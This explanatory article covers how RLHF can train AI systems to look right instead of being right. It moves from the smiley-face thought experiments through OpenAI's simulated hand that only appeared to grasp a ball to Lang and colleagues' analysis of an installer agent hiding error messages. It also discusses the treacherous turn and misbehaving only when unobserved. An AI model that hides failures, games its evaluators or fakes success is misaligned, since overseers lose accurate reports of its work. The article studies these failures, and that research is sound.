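# When AI trained on human judgement learns to look right instead of being right

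## What smiley-face cases were, and how AI learns from human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems. People compare or rate a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the system adjusts its behaviour to raise the predicted rating. Developers use it when they can recognise what they want, such as a helpful answer or a backflip, but cannot write it down as a formula. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls it the dominant technique for aligning large language models, the programs behind chatbots, with human goals and values.

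The method's weakness is that evaluators, the people whose judgements supply the training signal, rate what they believe the system did, and they can be wrong. A simulated robot hand may seem to hold an object it never touched, or a wrong answer may read better than a right one. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour earned the high rating. The result is an appearance exploit, which is behaviour that wins approval by looking good to the evaluator without achieving what the evaluator wanted.

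A related worry is older than the present method. In the 2000s a few writers argued about a very capable machine whose goal was some outward sign of human happiness, such as a smile. Nobody built such a machine, so the smiley-face cases are thought experiments rather than evidence.

### Smiles as a goal

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made the proposal that started the quarrel. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed giving intelligent machines emotions rather than restraining them by laws. He argued that laws are ambiguous and that a clever enough machine would find the loopholes. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this recogniser into more powerful machines, to reward them when people are happy and penalise them when people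 are not. Hibbard himself recognised that a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, asked whether a network that had learned to recognise smiling people would also accept a tiny picture of a smiley face. If so, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) that used the network as its values might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this drama. He thought the scenario contradicted itself, because it assumed a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

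Yudkowsky (2006) resolved the contradiction with a distinction, in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: Two draft papers*. Telling two pictures apart is trivial, since they consist of different pixels. Sorting pictures into "wanted" and "unwanted" is a different task, because nothing in a picture marks it as wanted. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. The rules "a smiling human" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit these examples perfectly. They differ only on a molecular smiley, which was not among the examples.

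Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* shows the scale of the problem. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into good and bad. Any realistic set of examples fits a vast number of these divisions, and the learning algorithm's own tendencies determine which one it learns. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about an army network that was meant to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. He admits he never traced the story to a source, so it proves nothing by itself.

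In his first reply to Hibbard, Yudkowsky argued that people would have no occasion to correct the mistake until it was too late. While the machine is weak, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody ever marks one as wrong. By the time it can make them, a few human frowns count for little against an enormous number of artificial smiles.

Hibbard had by then changed his design. In his message of 5 June 2006, he pointed to a 2004 proposal in which the machine keeps learning what happiness is, with human agreement as the reward for getting it right. Two days later he rejected hard-wired recognition outright, though he still doubted that it had to end badly. His best argument, in his message of 15 June, is that people largely agree on what counts as a human or a smile, and that a sufficiently intelligent learner will come to share this consensus if it is rewarded for agreeing with people. The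 argument depends heavily on that condition. Yudkowsky had already objected that a machine rewarded by signs of agreement might fill the world with tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!". Even if a machine can predict the human consensus, its objective may refer to the noises people make when they express that consensus rather than to the consensus itself.

In another version of the case, the machine recognises smiles correctly. Yudkowsky's essay supposes that it has learned exactly what Hibbard would call a smile. It behaves well while pleasing people is its only way to produce smiles, but once it has other ways, it fixes human faces into a permanent grin. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this the standard form of the case. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he gives the goal "Make us smile" and describes a machine meeting it in a way no designer intended, by paralysing the facial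 muscles into constant beaming smiles. He calls this a perverse instantiation. Hibbard's reply does not answer this version, because a better smile recogniser would score the paralysed faces just as highly.

Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A statistic may track something accurately until people start using it as a target, and then stop tracking it. Smiles track happiness because people mostly smile when they are happy, but that connection breaks once someone finds an easier way to produce smiles.

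All these cases assume a fixed objective that names an outward sign of the good, and a machine powerful enough to produce that sign in a way nobody foresaw. They don't require anyone to be fooled. A man whose face has frozen into a grin knows that something has gone wrong and would object if asked, but his answer has no effect on the objective. In RLHF it does have an effect, because evaluators can look at new behaviour and mark it down. Visibly horrible behaviour should therefore score badly, but behaviour whose faults evaluators don't notice can still score well.

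### From human choices to a trained system

The procedure took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up earlier versions to deep neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their systems controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. The system being trained is called the policy, a rule that turns a situation into an action. As the policy acted, the software cut its behaviour into clips one to two seconds long and showed them in pairs to a contractor, who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. The contractor picked the better clip, called them equal, or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. Each choice took three to five seconds on average.

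A neural network, the reward model, then learned to assign scores that explained the choices. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to earn higher scores. The changed policy produced new clips, some of which went to the contractor. On eight simulated robotics tasks, the policy performed nearly as well after 700 comparisons as it did when trained on the real score. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, for which no score existed. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and for the rest the policy had only the reward model's estimate of what a person would have preferred.

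With language models, the clip becomes a written answer and the situation becomes the user's prompt. In Coyne's outline, annotators rank several answers, and designers combine the rankings when more than one person judged the same item. A reward model then learns from the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A popular variant, Direct Preference Optimization, trains directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, but does not protect against mistakes in them.

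The step from choices to scores uses a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / [exp r(A) + exp r(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(A) − r(B))]).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Fitting the reward model means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

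Take a question with two possible answers, one plain and correct, the other polished and wrong. Evaluators who compare them choose the wrong one 60% of the time. The fitted scores must reproduce that figure, so the odds of 60 to 40 give

r(wrong) − r(correct) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

Now the policy trains on these scores. Developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because a policy that chases the score without restraint can degenerate into odd text. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The policy therefore maximises

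average score − β × (KL divergence from the starting model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1 and starting odds of 50:50, the odds in favour of the wrong answer become exp(0.405 / 0.1) = 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The policy now gives the wrong answer about 98% of the time.

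Training has turned the evaluators' modest preference for the wrong answer into near-certainty in the policy, and the size of this effect depends on the penalty. At β = 1 the policy would give the wrong answer 60% of the time, in line with the evaluators. At β = 0.1 even a 51% preference for the wrong answer would produce it about 60% of the time. At this lower β, training amplifies the preference for whichever answer the evaluators choose more than half the time, including the correct one. If they had chosen the correct answer 60% of the time, the trained policy would give it 98% of the time, which is a good part of why RLHF can get useful behaviour out of hurried and inconsistent raters.

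An ordinary comparison of the old and new models would hardly reveal the damage. If evaluators saw one answer from each, and identical answers counted as a draw, they would favour the new model about 55% of the time. This would look like a small but respectable improvement, even though accuracy had dropped from 50% to under 2%.

The usual remedies for unreliable raters don't help either. One is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Coyne finds this defensible for objective questions, based on the reasoning of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician who showed that a majority of fairly reliable judges is more reliable than any one of them. But when each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only about 35% of the time. Another remedy is to allow for carelessness, as Christiano and colleagues did by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers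 at random. In this example, that assumption widens the gap from 0.405 to about 0.452, because it treats part of the minority vote for the correct answer as noise. Both corrections suit random errors, but when errors lean the same way, the fitting procedure can't distinguish them from a preference.

This simplified example has a single question, a perfectly fitted reward model and a policy that reaches its optimum. A real language model answers many different prompts, and on many of them evaluators easily recognise the better answer. The arithmetic shows which way training pushes the model, but experiments are needed to find out how often real prompts lead evaluators to choose the worse answer more than half the time.

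### Three rewards and the gaps between them

"Reward" has so far meant several different things. The true reward is what people want from the system, which here is a correct answer. The human reward is what evaluators approve. The training reward is the score that the policy optimises. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the average true reward in the example falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. If the correct answer's training score is set at zero, the average training reward rises over the same period from about 0.2 to 0.4. Raising the training reward without raising the true reward is called reward hacking.

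Human approval sometimes defines the true reward, but not always. Coyne's analysis separates three jobs that annotators may be doing. They may extend the designers' own judgements to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or have authority to settle how the system should behave, much as a small legislature would. If a representative panel with that authority prefers a brisk tone, then a brisk tone is right, and there is no further fact about the right tone for the panel to be misled about. But this authority doesn't extend to facts about what the system did. A panel may approve a robot's work because it believes the robot picked up the cup, when the cup is still on the table.

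The human reward can differ from the true reward in two ways. One is observation error, where the evaluator can't see the decisive fact. In the setup used by Christiano and colleagues, the reward model takes the policy's observations and actions as input, and the human sees a short video. If a success and a failure produce the same video, no evaluator can rank one above the other, and more comparisons of the same kind would not help. To tell them apart, someone has to add a camera or inspect the object.

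A judgement error occurs when the evaluator has all the material needed but lacks the time or skill to judge it correctly. The polished wrong answer is a judgement error if a careful check of the text would have exposed it. The 2017 experiments hint at the same problem. With real human feedback, the policy never learned to beat the first level of the game Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game may be confusing and hard to evaluate. More time or better-qualified evaluators can reduce such errors.

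The training reward can also differ from the human reward. This reward-model error occurs when the reward model gives a high score to something that evaluators would reject if they saw it. The reward model is trained on a limited set of comparisons and has to extrapolate to everything else, while training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well, including outputs unlike any that people have judged. Yudkowsky's molecular smileys are an extreme case. Exploiting this error is reward hacking but not, strictly, an appearance exploit, because the output would not look right to the evaluators themselves. This is also the only error that more of the same human labels can fix, which is why the 2017 procedure kept sending people new clips from the current policy.

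A developer can often tell the errors apart by experiment. The developer first shows the high-scoring output to evaluators under the usual conditions. If they reject it, the reward model is at fault. If they accept it, the developer can give them more time with the same material or have an expert review it. If the verdict then changes, that suggests a judgement error. If the verdict changes only with new information about what happened, the evaluators could not see what they needed to judge the output.

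### "Tricking" without intending to

Researchers often write that a system "tricked" or "deceived" its evaluators. In ordinary speech those verbs imply a plan, but the procedure above doesn't require one. The policy in the worked example is a single number, the probability of giving the wrong answer, and training raised it because wrong answers scored higher. The policy contains no representation of the evaluator or the truth, yet after training it misleads people almost every time.

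Evolution can also produce deception that no animal planned. Hibbard, in his message of 15 June 2006, counted evolution as a form of reinforcement learning, in which survival and reproduction reinforce mutations. Harmless hoverflies have stripes like those of wasps, and birds leave them alone. The stripes persist because they deceive birds, in the sense that they cause a false belief or the bird equivalent of one.

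An intentional deceiver would also have to represent how things really are, predict what the evaluator will believe, and choose its output because of the belief it will produce. Bostrom describes something like this as the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well to avoid raising alarm until it is strong enough to resist human intervention. Training on human ratings might in principle produce such a system, but an appearance exploit alone is poor evidence of one, because simple selection by score predicts the same behaviour. To show intention, researchers would have to look inside the model, or find that it adapts its behaviour to what a particular evaluator can check in ways that its training rewards do not already explain.

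## The simulated robot that only seemed to grasp an object

A much-repeated example of an appearance exploit involves a simulated robot hand and a ball. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray of the AI company OpenAI described it in the company's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017), which announced the method of training on people's choices between short clips. The robot was supposed to grasp items, but it instead placed its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp to the evaluators, so they approved of it and training reinforced it.

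The post describes the case in only two sentences and one animation, in a passage on the method's difficulties. The accompanying paper doesn't mention it. In that paper, Christiano and colleagues report eight robotics tasks, such as hopping, swimming and bringing the tip of an arm to a target, none of which involves gripping anything. They also dropped the usual penalty for large forces at the joints, because a person watching a video can't see those forces. The rest of the score depended on positions, distances and speeds, which a video mostly shows. The good results on those tasks are therefore a poor guide to tasks where the decisive fact is out of view.

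### How a hand can seem to hold a ball it never touches

A camera turns a three-dimensional scene into a flat picture and loses depth on the way. In the simplest model of a camera, a point in the scene lands on the picture at

x = f · X / Z,

where X is the point's distance to the side of the camera's axis, Z is its distance in front of the camera, and f is a constant that depends on the lens. The same formula, with height in place of X, gives the vertical position.

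Suppose the object is 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away, and the gripper is 6 cm to the side and 60 cm away. (These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI gives no measurements.) X/Z is 10/100 = 0.1 for the object and 6/60 = 0.1 for the gripper. If their heights are in the same proportion, both appear at the same point in the picture, although they are about 40 cm apart. The gripper would appear at that point anywhere on the straight line from the camera to the object, but it can only grasp the object at the far end of that line.

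The match is not perfect, because apparent size also depends on distance. At 60 cm the gripper looks about 1.7 times as large as it would beside the object, and an evaluator who knew its proper size might notice, given time. But the contractors in the accompanying paper spent only a few seconds on each comparison, and a plain simulated scene may offer little to judge size by. OpenAI doesn't say how long the evaluators of the grasping robot looked, or what they knew about the hand. The case is mainly an observation error, with perhaps some judgement error. Later theory formally treats observation errors as feedback from an evaluator with a partial view.

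Contractors on the paper's robotics tasks could also click "can't tell". They were told they would need this often in one task, when a pendulum had swung off the side of the screen. The button works when evaluators notice that something is missing, but a hand covering a ball looks like a successful grasp rather than missing information.

### How training arrives at the false grasp

The policy doesn't need to know about the camera or the person watching. At first the robot moves at random. In a few clips the hand happens to cover the ball, and evaluators prefer these to clips where the hand is off to one side. The reward model learns to give high scores to positions where the hand covers the ball, and the policy shifts toward them.

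The grasping robot's reward model may have had the true positions of the hand and ball in its input, if it worked from the robot's own observations like the reward models in the paper. It would still have learned to reward placing the hand on the camera's line of sight to the ball, because this predicted the evaluators' choices.

Some invented figures show how far this can go. Suppose that before training, the policy really grasps the ball in 0.1% of attempts, hovers convincingly in front of it in 3%, and plainly misses in the rest. Evaluators can't tell a grasp from a hover, and they prefer either to a miss 90% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, both then score ln 9 ≈ 2.2 above a miss. With a drift penalty of β = 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of each against a miss by 9^4 = 6,561. After training, it hovers in about 96% of attempts, grasps in about 3% and misses in fewer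 than 1%. To the evaluators, the success rate appears to have risen from about 3% to over 99%.

Hovering is more common after training here only because it was more common to begin with. The two behaviours get the same score, so training leaves the ratio between them at 30 to 1. The robotics experiments of 2017 used an algorithm without this exact penalty, which can let the more common behaviour increase its share because it supplies more of the rewarded experience. Hovering was plausibly easier to find by chance, since a grip requires the right depth and fingers that close at the right moment. Longer training would not correct the fault, because a real grasp scores no higher.

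### The white lines, and a task that did not need them

The team added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily estimate depth. OpenAI reports that this addressed the problem but doesn't explain how the lines were laid out. A line can help by showing what is in front of it. For example, if a line crosses the table 80 cm from the camera and the hand hides part of it, the hand must be closer than the line and can't be holding an object at 100 cm.

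A remedy like this can leave the learning algorithm unchanged, because it changes the evaluators' choices. In the example above, suppose that evaluators who can see the lines prefer a real grasp to hovering 90% of the time, and rate hovering no better than a miss. The same starting policy and the same penalty now lead to a real grasp in about 87% of attempts. This calculation assumes that evaluators see real grasps. If only one attempt in a thousand is a real grasp, 900 comparisons of randomly chosen clips would include only about two, so a real training run might also need help finding the right behaviour.

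The lines worked because someone noticed that the robot wasn't really grasping the object, despite the good ratings, and knew which cue was missing. Both steps are fairly easy in a simulator, which stores the exact position of every object and can show the scene from another angle. OpenAI doesn't say how the team found the fault.

More comparisons could not have exposed the false grasp, but they did matter for a different fault described in the accompanying paper. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the policy for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The reward model had failed to capture the whole task, even though people could see the game well enough to judge it. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should keep giving feedback as the policy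 changes.

The post's main success was a backflip, a task that evaluators could judge by sight. The Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned it while its policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, which produced a flip they found much less elegant. Evaluators can recognise a backflip on video because the visible motion is the thing people want, and they can see when the Hopper fails to turn over. The Hopper also moves only in a vertical plane, so a side view loses no information about depth.

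The comparison with the grasping robot is not controlled. The researchers, who knew the system well, judged the backflips themselves, whereas OpenAI doesn't identify the people who rated the grasps. The tasks also differ in how hard they are to learn. Still, visibility explains why a simple visual aid for the evaluators could help with grasping but would have been pointless for the backflips.

### What OpenAI left out

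OpenAI doesn't say how many times it trained the grasping robot, how many of those runs ended in a false grasp, or how often the robot really grasped the object before and after the team added the lines. OpenAI writes that it "addressed" the problem, which could mean that the robot learned to grip objects reliably or only that the false grasp went away. The post mentions tricked evaluators "in some domains", but describes only this case.

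The animation doesn't settle these questions. It shows the fault, but it also includes the white lines meant to fix it, so it can't be exactly what the evaluators first saw. The lines help viewers spot the gap between hand and ball, and the original evaluators didn't have them.

The measured results in the paper are limited too. Each robotics curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, while the others average five runs. But those curves show how well the policy did on the true score. The only evidence for the grasping robot is the developers' account and a clip. That is reasonable evidence that the behaviour occurred, since they were reporting an embarrassing failure of their own method, but it can't be used to estimate how often such training goes wrong.

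### How the story changed in the retelling

People who retold the story gave the robot a motive. OpenAI had come close to this by writing that policies can "trick the evaluators", although it said only that the robot appeared to be grasping. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, which had worked with OpenAI on the method, then published *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018), a list of systems that satisfied the letter of an objective without achieving what the designers intended. In a later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, the entry for the robot hand says that it "pretends to grasp an object" to trick the evaluator.

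That entry names the 2017 paper as the original source, but its link leads to OpenAI's post. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues repeated the misattribution in *Specification gaming* (2020), where they credited the animation to the paper and wrote that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator" by hovering between the camera and the object. Jan Leike and Shane Legg co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the 2020 article, so the retelling came partly from people involved in the research, but it added no new data. Neither the list entry nor the article mentions the white lines, and the 2017 paper contains nothing about grasping.

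*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites the right source and stays close to it, though it calls the manipulator a "claw" and the object a "ball". The animation does show a ball. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes the agent as positioning the hand "to create an illusion of depth". This is nearly backwards, because the picture lacked depth information and the evaluators wrongly took the hand and the object to be at the same distance from the camera. All these versions go back to the same post, so having several of them doesn't strengthen the evidence.

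### Was it just a bad camera angle?

A learning algorithm that works exactly as it should will still learn a false grasp if people mistakenly approve it. The problem is therefore no less serious if, as a sceptic can say, the experimenters chose a poor camera angle and then corrected it. Krakovna and colleagues' explanation of specification gaming supports the sceptic about the cause, because they blame the way people set up the task, including the training environment, rather than the learning algorithm. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Amodei described the results of the research as a whole as limited to very simple environments.

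Another defence of human feedback, which holds for many famous examples, is that people rarely reward a glitch, so training on their choices seldom leads to one. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's underside. It flipped the red block over instead. A person comparing clips would have marked that down. The hovering hand is a counterexample because the glitch looked like success.

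Richer feedback of the kind people discussed at the time would not have helped much either. The Register's report mentions a suggestion that evaluators might point to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour, but someone who believed the hand was holding the ball would have pointed to the hand. Krakovna and colleagues note that additional feedback can correct attempts to exploit a faulty reward model, but in this case the feedback had to come from people with a better view.

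There is a larger dispute over whether someone can always supply the missing cue. Ngo and colleagues expect closer scrutiny to become less effective as policies gain situational awareness, meaning the ability to use knowledge about themselves and their circumstances, including what their supervisors look for. Such a policy could limit its misbehaviour to cases where it predicts that nobody will notice. The grasping robot is not evidence that this happens, because blind selection explains everything it did. Ngo and colleagues also argue that, even without such awareness, supervisors who penalise the misbehaviour they catch may find it hard to tell whether the policy has improved or only become subtler. The robot's developers could settle that question by reading off the distance between hand and ball, but a long document or a long-term prediction has no such measurement.

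## The software installer that hides its error messages

People who rate an AI agent's work on a computer may see only a log of its output. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed mathematically what RLHF does in this situation. Earlier theory assumed that the evaluator sees everything that happens. Under that assumption, unlimited comparisons reveal how much the evaluator values every course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues changed only this assumption. In their model, the policy sees the full state of the computer and the evaluator sees part of it, but the learning algorithm proceeds as if the evaluator had seen it all.

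### Two packages and one log

In the main example, an agent installs two packages on a user's machine. The first is the driver for an Nvidia graphics card, which always installs correctly. The second is CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general calculations on the card, which installs correctly with probability p. After installing the driver, the agent can stop, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with `2> /dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages but keeps all other output. The evaluator sees the output but not the commands.

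The driver is worth 1 point to the evaluator, and a working CUDA installation is worth another 10. A failed CUDA installation is worth −5, because it may break something, and a failure the agent hides is worth −5 − r, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of concealment. A run's total is its return, G. G is therefore 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after the driver, −4 if CUDA fails openly, and −4 − r if the agent hides the failure.

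A hidden failure and a decision to stop leave the same log, with one line about the driver and nothing about CUDA. The evaluator has to guess which of the two happened. Lang and colleagues write the guess as a belief B(s | o), the probability that the evaluator gives to a course of events s after seeing the observations o. For the silent log it comes down to one number, the evaluator's suspicion h that silence conceals a failure. The evaluator then values the silent log at

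(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

More generally, the apparent return of a run is the average of the true returns of everything that might have produced its log, weighted by the evaluator's belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where O(s) is the log that s produces and the sum covers every possible s′. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator chooses between logs by the Bradley-Terry formula, with these averages as the scores. A standard learner fits scores to the runs themselves, and the only scores that reproduce the choices are the apparent returns, give or take a constant. So if each course of events always produces the same log, and comparisons are unlimited, RLHF favours the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, rather than the highest average true return, J. The result also covers Direct Preference Optimization.

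With p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the agent's options after the driver compare as follows.

| Option | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Attempt CUDA, normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, errors discarded | 3 | 4.5 |

The agent ought to attempt CUDA openly, but training leads it to discard the errors.

### How suspicious the evaluator has to be

The two ways of attempting CUDA differ only when the installation fails. An open failure scores −4, and a hidden one scores whatever the silent log is worth. Hiding pays as long as 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

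h < 5 / (5 + r).

At r = 1 the threshold is 5/6, so an evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that silence means a concealed failure before concealment stops being worthwhile. The threshold falls to 50% at r = 5 and 20% at r = 20. The more evaluators dislike concealment, the less suspicion they need to deter it, because even a small chance of it makes a silent log look bad to them. The reliability of the installation doesn't affect the threshold.

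Once training has produced an agent that always discards errors, every silent log it leaves comes from a failure, so the right level of suspicion is 100%, even though 50% may seem sensible for an ambiguous log. An evaluator who updated their estimate as the policy changed would raise it past the threshold, and further training would then favour open logging. The correct belief and the policy depend on each other. Lang and colleagues prove that the apparent and true averages are equal if the evaluator knows the exact policy behind each log and reasons perfectly about it. They consider this unrealistic because the evaluator would need complete knowledge of both the policy and the environment.

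If CUDA succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, but no level of evaluator suspicion teaches it to do so. Discarding errors always looks better than stopping, since it leaves either the same silent log or a visible success. Take p = 0.1 and r = 1. A completely trusting evaluator values stopping at 1 and the attempt with hidden errors at 2, although the true return of that attempt is −3.4. If the evaluator is 90% suspicious, hiding errors looks worse than an open attempt, but so does stopping. The evaluator values stopping at −4.4 and the open attempt at −2.5, so the agent goes ahead with an installation that fails nine times in ten. It loses 3.5 points of true return compared with stopping, because the evaluator would have suspected that the silent log hid a failure.

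### Two ways to look better than the best policy

These failures are the two that Lang and colleagues define. For each run, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the shortfall in the other direction. Averaged over a policy's runs, the two errors define the failures, always in comparison with a truly optimal policy:

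- **Deceptive inflation**: the average overestimation error is higher, and so is the apparent return.
- **Overjustification**: the average underestimation error is lower, and so is the true return.

The paper's main theorem applies when no policy is both truly optimal and optimal for RLHF. In that case, if a given course of events always produces the same observations, the RLHF-optimal policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

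The proof is short. On any run, the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs − J = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻).

Compared with the truly optimal policy, the RLHF-optimal one has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger. The right-hand side can grow only if overestimation rises, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation, or underestimation falls, which meets the definition of overjustification. In the table, hiding errors raises the agent's apparent return from 3.5 to 4.5 and lowers its true return from 3.5 to 3, leaving a gap of 1.5 that is all overestimation.

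The identity also implies that the true return lost in training can't exceed the rise in overestimation plus the fall in underestimation. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the loss, which may be trivial or enormous.

An agent trained with RLHF would lower its apparent return by making the evaluator wrongly pessimistic or by correcting an evaluator who is wrongly optimistic. It therefore has a reason to report good news that the evaluator has missed, but no reason to report bad news, even when it didn't cause the bad news. In one of the appendix's examples, some runs begin in a bad state that the evaluator can't distinguish from a better one. In those runs, the trained policy passes up a reward to leave a record that could also have come from the better state.

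These definitions don't refer to the agent's intentions. In *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Emmons, a co-author of the paper, whether a policy might count as deceptive merely because the evaluator reasons badly. For example, a robot might open a refrigerator door and its owner might conclude that it has cleaned the house. Emmons replied that the definition deliberately ignores what the agent knows and covers deception that the agent learns by trial and error. He argued that the definition makes most sense for trained policies, because training will select the door-opening only if it earns better ratings.

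The comparison with an optimal policy was also a choice. One test case considered was an agent that recites the phone book. This would leave people with more accurate beliefs, but it would be odd to call every other agent deceptive for not doing it. Tying the definition to reward and to a policy that does the job well avoids this result. But Filan pointed out that if the best policy happens to correct the evaluator's mistakes along the way, a policy that leaves them uncorrected can count as deceptive, which is also odd.

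The argument doesn't really depend on RLHF. Emmons thought, subject to checking the mathematics, that it would apply to any process that maximises how good people think the outcome is. The proof supports him, since it uses only the two averages. A customer who tries several contractors and keeps the one whose work looks best is also choosing by apparent return.

### The installer that logs too much

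A second example shows overjustification on its own. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the NumPy installer prints only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The agent can instead switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the evaluator doesn't want to read. A working NumPy adds 5 to the payoff, a failure subtracts 1, and the unwanted text after a success subtracts r.

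Let t be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a successful installation when the log contains nothing about NumPy. Counting from the point where Python is in place, skipping NumPy appears to be worth 5t, though it is really worth nothing. Verbose logging is worth 5 − r with probability p and −1 otherwise, or p(6 − r) − 1 on average, and the evaluator sees this correctly. The agent learns to log verbosely if

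t < [p(6 − r) − 1] / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 30%. Below it, the agent accepts the penalty for a long log to prove that it did the work. Above it, the agent skips NumPy and gets credit for a silent success. Installing NumPy with default logging is the best policy whenever p exceeds 1/6, but the agent never learns it, because a silent success looks exactly like doing nothing and an attempt also risks a visible error.

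Lang and colleagues use an example to explain why informing people can be a fault. A doctoral student meets an advisor for an hour each week. The student could cover last week's work in fifteen minutes and leave the rest of the meeting for planning the next steps, but instead spends the whole hour on it. This tells the advisor more but wastes the time they needed for planning. Filan suggested to Emmons that people might welcome such behaviour from an AI they have reason to distrust. Emmons agreed that it could be seen as a loss of efficiency that comes with caution, and said he wouldn't necessarily class it as a new danger.

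The formal definition of overjustification is broader than the word suggests. At 90% trust, the agent that skips NumPy meets the conditions for both overjustification and deceptive inflation. Under the best policy, the evaluator slightly undervalues silent successes, by 0.25 points on average. Skipping NumPy removes that underestimation and lowers the true return, which is all the definition requires, even though the agent does nothing to justify its work. The theorem's "overjustification" is therefore best read as describing a policy's effect on these two quantities. It includes agents that go too far to show they are doing well, but also some that simply skip work.

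### If the learner knows what the evaluator believes

The standard learner goes wrong partly because it treats the evaluator's ratings as based on what happened rather than on what the evaluator thinks happened. Emmons illustrated the remedy to Filan with the example of a faulty screen that swaps red and blue. A person who prefers red will choose things that are really blue, because they look red on the screen. A learner that accounts for the swap can infer that the person prefers red.

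The same idea works completely for the NumPy example. Suppose the evaluator's trust is 90% and the learner has this figure. The evaluator rates the silent log 4.5 points above Python alone. The learner can calculate the value of Python alone from other logs, where what happened is certain. The extra 4.5 points must come from the 90% chance of a working NumPy, which makes NumPy worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. The learner can now infer that a silent installation is better than a verbose one, even though the evaluator was never certain of having seen a silent installation.

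In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the evaluator thinks the two cases equally likely, a learner can infer only their average value, 10, from the ratings. The ratings would be the same if a success without discarded errors were worth 0 and a success with them were worth 20. A learner that settled on those values would teach the agent to discard errors, even if it modeled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

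Lang and colleagues call the set of these undetectable changes the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs and Γ turns rewards for single states into returns for whole runs. A change belongs to this set if it comes from some assignment of rewards to states and averages to zero, under the evaluator's belief, for every log. Adding it to the true return leaves every choice probability unchanged. By the theorem, even unlimited comparisons determine the return only up to this ambiguity and a constant, so the learner needs another source of information to choose among the remaining return functions. The appendix includes a case where a return function that fits the feedback perfectly leads to a worse policy than ignoring the evaluator's limited view would.

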